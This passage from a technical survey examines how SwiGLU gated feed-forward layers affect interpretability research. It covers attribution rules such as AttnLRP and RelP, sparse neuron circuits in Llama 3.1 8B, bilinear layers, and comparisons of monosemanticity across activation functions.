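Because the activation function has only one input, Achtibat and colleagues use an identity rule that gives that input all the credit. For SiLU, x·σ(x), this amounts to treating σ(x) as a constant. The ordinary gradient gives different results, especially below zero. At SiLU's minimum, near x = −1.28, the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit even though the output is −0.28.

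The table shows both methods applied to one SwiGLU neuron with a linear reading of 3. Each pair of credits lists the gate reading first and the linear reading second.

| Gate reading | Activation | Gradient × input | AttnLRP's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.28 | 6.54 and 5.28 | 2.64 and 2.64 |
| −1 | −0.81 | −0.22 and −0.81 | −0.40 and −0.40 |
| −1.28 | −0.84 | 0 and −0.84 | −0.42 and −0.42 |

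When the gate is open, the gradient assigns credit totalling more than twice the activation, mostly because the unit multiplies the gate by the linear reading, which is a human design choice. When the gate is closed, the gradient assigns nearly all the credit to the linear reading because of the dip in SiLU. GELU also has a dip, so it causes the same kind of distortion.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP, their full set of rules, on LLaMA 2 7B. They replaced input tokens in order of estimated importance, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area means the ranking is more faithful to the model. On Wikipedia text, gradient times input scored 0.18, an earlier relevance method 7.85 and AttnLRP 10.93. On film reviews, the scores were 0.12, 1.72 and 2.50. In Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts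 model, they checked how often the top-ranked token lay inside the marked answer to a question. It did so 50% of the time with the earlier relevance method and 96% with AttnLRP. These results don't isolate the effect of the product rule for gates, because AttnLRP also changes how credit passes through attention.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues brought the same ideas to attribution patching. Their method, RelP, replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. It treats the scale factor in normalisation and the σ(x) in SiLU as constants, and halves the credit that passes through each side of a gate. They compared it with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to name the person receiving an object. The table shows the correlation with activation patching for feed-forward layer outputs.

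| Model | Feed-forward layer | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GELU, no gate | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | GELU, no gate | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | GELU, no gate | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | GELU, no gate | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | GELU, no gate | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | SwiGLU | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | SwiGLU | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | GeGLU | 0.910 | 0.952 |

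RelP improved the estimate in every model. Attribution patching, the older method, failed worst in GPT-2 Large, which has no gate, so the gate can't be the main reason that method is unreliable. Normalisation is a more likely cause, at least in the residual stream, where earlier researchers had already blamed it. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest model in the test, where its estimates were also poor for the residual stream (0.549) and attention (0.569). The model's size could explain this just as well as SwiGLU could.

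The half rule is also a convention that suits some questions better than others. It gives the right total when an experiment removes both readings completely, whereas the gradient gives double. When the experiment changes the readings only slightly, the gradient is right and the half rule gives half the effect. Scaling every component's credit by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, so the test above would not detect a uniform halving. But the halving is not uniform, because credit that passes through several gates is halved several times, while credit that travels along the residual stream is not. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test RelP on the gated models without the half rule, so the rule's separate contribution is unknown.

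The multiplication in a gated layer also matters more than the exact activation function in other methods. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) recovers a gated layer's weights from its responses to chosen inputs. The steps are the same for SwiGLU and GeGLU, though some formulas differ.

### Circuits made of neurons

A better attribution rule allowed researchers to return to neurons as the units of a circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 SwiGLU neurons. They used a standard grammar test in which the model must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence types, they chose the circuit using 300 sentence pairs and tested it on 40 others.

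To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activity and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. Faithfulness is the share of the original preference that remains:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

If the whole model favours "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone favours it by 3.6, and a model with every unit set to its average value shows no preference, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. If the circuit is complete, setting only its units to their average values should also remove the preference.

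Two changes made neuron circuits much smaller. Earlier studies had treated the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before the output matrix mixes them, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then replaced integrated gradients, which averages gradients over ten steps between two inputs, with RelP. After both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. These circuits were as small as those built from Llama Scope features and had no autoencoder reconstruction error. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

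These results weaken an earlier argument for features over neurons. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 100 autoencoder features to explain most of the model's behaviour on this task, but roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half. Much of that gap may have come from where researchers measured the neurons. But the connections between neurons are less compact. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

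*SGA-Sparse* (2026) compared skipping neurons in trained SwiGLU models based on the size of the gate's output with skipping them based on the size of the linear reading. With 85% of neurons skipped in Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 9.8 percentage points higher when neurons were ranked by linear reading than by gate output. A neuron with a small gate output can still have a large activation if its linear reading is large, so gate output alone is a poor guide to which neurons matter.

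Arora and colleagues also studied questions that need two steps, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had previously traced this task in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which cover several layers together. Arora and colleagues traced it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using only neurons. They found 257 neurons with large attribution scores for the Dallas question and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups in the transcoder study.

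The groups were tested by multiplying their activations by a constant between −4 and 4. All but the "state" group, five of the six, changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, led the model to name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

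This is good evidence that SwiGLU neurons can support circuit analysis, because the interventions act on the model itself. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is easy to understand, because the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the 257 and the researchers selected them for having clear descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

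The descriptions came from an automated system that Choi and colleagues built in 2024. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model writes 20 candidate descriptions. A second model, trained for this purpose, tries to predict the neuron's activity from each description, and the system keeps the description that yields the most accurate predictions. The description of the layer-23 neuron concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

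Arora and colleagues list each of the circuit's 23 neurons with the sign of its activation, and 13 of the activations are negative. A tool that collected only positive activations would have missed more than half of the circuit. However, the sign alone doesn't show whether the gate was open.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bills and colleagues' automated descriptions correlated with neuron activity at 0.8 or better for more than 1,000 GPT-2 neurons, but failed to capture the behaviour of the vast majority. GPT-2 is an earlier model without gates, so SwiGLU did not introduce the problem of poor descriptions.

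Testing on ordinary text better shows how widely neuron circuits apply. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that were often important together, and divided the graph into groups. They then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed only if removing it changed the model's prediction and removing the other neurons in the same layers instead preserved the prediction.

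One group of six neurons, in six layers, helps the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but with the six neurons removed it becomes "crucial". Shilov and colleagues measured such changes with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers, the six plus four that are important on most kinds of text, gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so the other five seem to compensate.

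The groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The study therefore confirms that small groups of SwiGLU neurons can have recognisable functions, but it leaves most predictions unexplained. Some of these predictions may involve too many neurons for this approach, and the search may have missed other groups.

### Removing the activation function

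Pearce and colleagues changed the model to make it easier to analyse. They used bilinear layers, which keep the gate's multiplication but drop SiLU. Each output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and the layer's weights alone determine the coefficients.

For any output direction, the layer computes xᵀQx, where Q is a matrix built from the weights. Since Q can always be made symmetric without changing the result, it breaks down into perpendicular directions vᵢ, its eigenvectors, each with a strength λᵢ:

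xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

For example, suppose one neuron multiplies the first input x₁ by the second input x₂. This product equals

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

With inputs 3 and 2, the product is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. The first term grows when the inputs agree, and the second grows when they differ. A researcher can read both directions from the weights without running the model on any text. With SiLU in the gate, no such exact expansion exists, because the factor σ(g·x) changes with every input.

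In a small model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues used this method to find a circuit for negation. One output feature raises the probability of positive words after "not". Two input features, one for negation and one that favours negative words such as "bad", activate it together but have little effect alone, so the circuit behaves like a logical "and". The output feature's matrix has two unusually large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Their two directions alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66 when it was active and 0.76 when it was strongly active.

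Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many features in three models. For most features, two directions gave a correlation above 0.75. The result depended strongly on how long they trained the autoencoder that supplied the features. In one layer, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether the features fit the layer's computation. The method also needs data in deeper models, because the autoencoder learns its features from text.

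The bilinear layer performs only slightly worse than SwiGLU. In Shazeer's comparison, its final log-perplexity was within 0.012 of SwiGLU's. Pearce and colleagues measured the difference again with models of about 30 million parameters.

| Training | Bilinear loss | ReGLU loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same amount of time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

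SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but the bilinear model ran faster, so the difference disappeared when both had equal training time. Faster code for SwiGLU could restore its advantage.

Researchers can also turn an existing SwiGLU model into a bilinear one by lowering β, the parameter that the 2017 search added to SiLU, from 1 to 0, which makes the activation function linear. Pearce and colleagues lowered β over 120 million tokens of training in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

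Bilinear layers are the clearest sign that the activation function, rather than the product, blocks one kind of analysis. But the largest language model whose features Pearce and colleagues analysed had 335 million parameters, and they did not compare how well people understand bilinear and SwiGLU models of equal quality.

### Does SwiGLU make a model harder to interpret?

Some researchers expect gating to make models easier to interpret. The 2026 survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* argues that gates reduce the mixing of features by sending different inputs along different paths. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated layers may let a model store more features while keeping few neurons active. Neither work tests its idea by training models with and without a gate.

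Comparisons between model families are easier because the models already exist. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and counted how many attention heads had to be removed to cause 80% of the possible loss in performance on a task.

| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient of an object | 2 to 5 heads | 1 head |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 and 28 heads (the smallest model could not do the task) | 2 to 6 heads |
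| Recalling facts known to all models in the family | 50 to 135 heads | 1 head |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads in Qwen2.5 share their keys and values. But Qwen2.5 also uses SwiGLU, while Pythia uses ungated GELU. Venkatesh doesn't discuss this, but does acknowledge differences in training data, tokenizer and training method. The fact-recall prompts were also sentences to complete for Pythia but questions for Qwen2.5.

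Having few critical heads also doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is small. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in the first layer for both name and fact recall. Damage that early could disrupt the model's processing of almost any text. Venkatesh's control, which removed a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out. The results show that a SwiGLU model can have bottlenecks in its attention, but they are not evidence for or against SwiGLU.

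Researchers who train their own models can redesign the activation function to make neurons easier to interpret. One group designed SoLU, which computes x·softmax(x). This makes the neurons in a layer compete, so fewer are active at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that SoLU makes many more neurons explainable, but not the more complex ones in later layers. Few models use SoLU, so this result provides little evidence about the neurons in current models.

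*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) compared four activation functions in networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons. The data came in 25 clusters, and in each cluster a different input determined the answer. A neuron counted as specialised if its input weights pointed almost entirely towards one cluster and the input that mattered there. In gated networks, both of a neuron's input weight vectors had to meet this condition. A specialised neuron counted as monosemantic if more than half of its squared activity came from its own cluster.

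| Activation | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | Monosemantic, share of specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

The first and third rows differ only in the human-designed gate, which raised the monosemantic share from 66% to 96% in this experiment. The third and fourth differ only in the activation function, and SiLU, which was found by search, lowered the share to 72%, undoing most of the gain. GELU also did worse than ReLU, which suggests that smooth activation functions in general lower the share.

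On average, 67% of a specialised SwiGLU neuron's total squared activity came from its own cluster, against 95% for ReGLU. A leak through closed gates could explain the drop, although Abedsoltan and colleagues did not test this. Even weak activity adds up across the 24 other clusters. If a neuron's squared activity in each of them is 2% of that in its own cluster, only 68% of the total comes from its own cluster.

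The ranking changes when neurons that were both specialised and monosemantic are counted as a share of all active neurons. That share was about 42% with ReGLU and 41% with SwiGLU, compared with 36% for GELU and 10% for ReLU. Using SiLU instead of ReLU in the gate barely lowered this share, because more SwiGLU neurons specialised.

These networks' task was also easier than language modeling. The clusters were well separated and far fewer than the neurons, so the networks had little need for superposition. In a language model with more features than neurons, a gate might instead help pack several features into one neuron.
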